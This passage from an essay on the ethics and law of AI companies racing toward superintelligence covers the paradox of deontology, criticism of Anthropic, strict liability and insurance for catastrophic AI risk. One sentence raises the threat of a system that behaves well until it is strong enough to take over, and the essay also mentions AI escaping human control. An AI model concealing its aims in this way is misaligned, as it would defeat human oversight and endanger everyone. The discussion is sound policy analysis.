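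The bus example also helps explain the paradox of deontology, the objection that rules against causing harm defeat their own aim. In the model with three developers, a careful company that obeys the rule by staying out of the race raises the chance that somebody destroys humanity from 82.7% to 86.4%.

A defender of the rule can reply that it gives each person the aim of not destroying humanity herself, rather than a shared aim of making such acts rare. Similarly, you should keep your own promise even if breaking it would get two other people to keep theirs. Kagan would ask why anyone should care more about her own promises than about promises in general, so the reply describes the rule better than it justifies it.

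The rule has bad results when only some companies follow it, but its defender can reply that letting companies join the race whenever they think themselves safer than the others has bad results when every company does so. They would probably all join, since most companies think well of themselves. If they all obeyed the rule instead, nobody would build dangerous AI.

Carlsmith thinks we are in the first situation, because some developers appear willing to go ahead whatever anyone else does. This may be true, but it is also convenient for their competitors to believe. The participant who described Bob compared this belief to a general's claim that war is inevitable and the only question is how quickly it will end, which would keep the general from ever feeling responsible for starting one.

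The kind of race also matters. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by building, no matter what the others do. But the critic of marginal risk pointed out that if building superintelligence means an 80% chance of dying, a sensible company wouldn't want to build it even without competitors. Its situation would be more like a stag hunt, a game in which everyone is willing to cooperate as long as they trust the others to do so. The companies would then need a way to check that their rivals had stopped, and could accept an agreement without giving up anything they wanted.

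In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) says he isn't confident whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances. His position shows why it is useful to separate the senses of responsibility, because we can be unsure whether a company may race and still be sure that, if it does, it must work hard for an agreement to stop, including one that would make it lose its lead.

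### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and a group of scientists, lawyers and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company has weakened its safety pledges, lobbied for self-serving regulation, and used its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. It ends by rejecting the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories by November 24. The signatories include Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton, whose work on withdrawing aid and on compensation is relevant to the same questions.

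Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that the signatories include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, so they can't all believe that building superintelligence is wrong. Their shared complaint is mostly about blame. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and Anthropic's own warnings are good evidence that it knows about the risk. But a company that built the same models without warning anyone would be no safer, and the public would know less about the danger. The charge of recklessness also assumes that the risk is unjustified, which Anthropic's defenders deny.

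The claim about reputation is more damaging to the defence that others would build AI anyway. If people invest in Anthropic or work there because they think it is safe, and would otherwise have stayed out of AI, the company adds more to the race than an ordinary competitor would.

The complaint about weakened pledges concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. According to Constantin, the Center says that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February. A company that stops alone may fall behind, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, and the faster pace encourages companies to weaken them further. If that is right, a company that cites its rivals' behavior as a justification helped cause some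 of that behavior.

In Nolan's article about Anthropic's split with much of the AI safety community, a spokesperson defended the company by saying that it has sought "a race to the top on safety", by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given the same defence in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. For example, Anthropic had its Mythos models in February but kept them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost the company much of its lead, which had been several months.

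That is evidence that Anthropic will accept some losses for safety, but it doesn't show that the company would accept the crippling losses Carlsmith worries about. Amodei also said that the strategy works only for a company at the frontier, so the defence requires Anthropic to keep building some of the world's most dangerous systems for as long as its rivals do.

### What the law requires of people who create a danger

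The common law of countries such as England and the United States distinguishes sharply between causing harm and allowing it. Someone who watches a stranger drown in a shallow pond has usually broken no law, although a few American states and many European countries punish people who refuse to give easy help. But someone who creates a danger, even innocently, generally has to take reasonable care to prevent it from hurting anyone. For example, a driver whose truck breaks down across a dark road must try to warn other drivers, but a passing cyclist doesn't have to.

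Under these rules, an AI company may ignore diseases it could cure, but not dangers its own models create. Courts would still have to decide what counts as reasonable care and whether a model's own choices break the chain of causation.

For most accidents, victims must prove that somebody was careless. Under strict liability, which covers abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, a company must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. To decide whether an activity qualifies, American courts mainly ask whether it remains very dangerous despite reasonable care and whether it is uncommon. Like Feinberg's hiker, the company may go ahead but must pay for the damage.

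Courts have also dealt with the claim that the harm would have happened anyway. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, American courts have held that a person who carelessly started one of them is liable. But what would otherwise have happened can affect how much the defendant owes. In a 1932 New Hampshire case, a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electric company's wire as he fell, and died of the shock. The court said that if the fall would have killed him, the company had deprived him of very little life. Similarly, if a rival would have caused the same harm, that might reduce the damages an AI company owes, but it wouldn't automatically excuse the company.

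The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. The case is strong for training, since only a few companies train the most powerful models and they admit they can't guarantee control. It is weaker for deployment, because using AI has become common. Weil also recommends compulsory insurance, and extra damages when a company causes a limited accident that could easily have been a catastrophe.

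American states have mostly chosen other methods. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California gave up liability provisions to get its law passed. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that lawmakers modelled on the other two states' bills, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

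Members of Congress have proposed going further. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability for its misuse. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for victims to sue developers.

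### Paying before the disaster

Liability encourages companies to be careful because they expect to pay for the harm they do, but no company can lose more than it owns. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion causes ten million deaths, and a court values each life at only $1 million. The owners would bear at most a tenth of the $10 trillion in damages, which gives them too little reason to prevent the disaster. If the company kills everyone, the owners pay nothing, so liability gives them no reason to avoid extinction beyond the fact that they would die too.

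Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, because an insurer that might have to pay would inspect the company's safeguards and charge less for better ones. But the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a statement in Anthropic's share filing that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Insurers would also have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since nobody would survive to make a claim. So insurance reduces that risk only if the precautions that prevent smaller disasters also prevent extinction.

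Weil's extra damages are meant to solve this by making companies pay for near misses. At $1 million a life, the death of eight billion people is a loss of $8 quadrillion. If a certain kind of failure leads to a million minor accidents for every extinction, a penalty of $8 billion per accident would make companies take the whole danger into account, and the largest companies could afford it. If it leads to only a thousand minor accidents for every extinction, the penalty would have to be $8 trillion, which would bankrupt any of them. And a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over would cause no minor accidents to penalize.

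If companies had to pay a charge before training or releasing a model, collecting it would not depend on anyone surviving. If the charge equalled the expected harm, a company would save $8 billion for every one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction. For an 8% risk, the charge would be $640 trillion, the same as compensating everyone in advance, so in practice it would ban any model that dangerous. Somebody would have to estimate the risk, and experts disagree enormously about it, but a regulator without shares in the company would have less reason to underestimate it.

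A government can also forbid the activity. In November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups argue in their complaint that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products as inevitable.

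Such an order would cover five rivals at once, so none of them could object that the other four would carry on while it stopped. They could still point to developers in China. That objection has some force, but it is at least as good a reason to negotiate with China as to keep racing.
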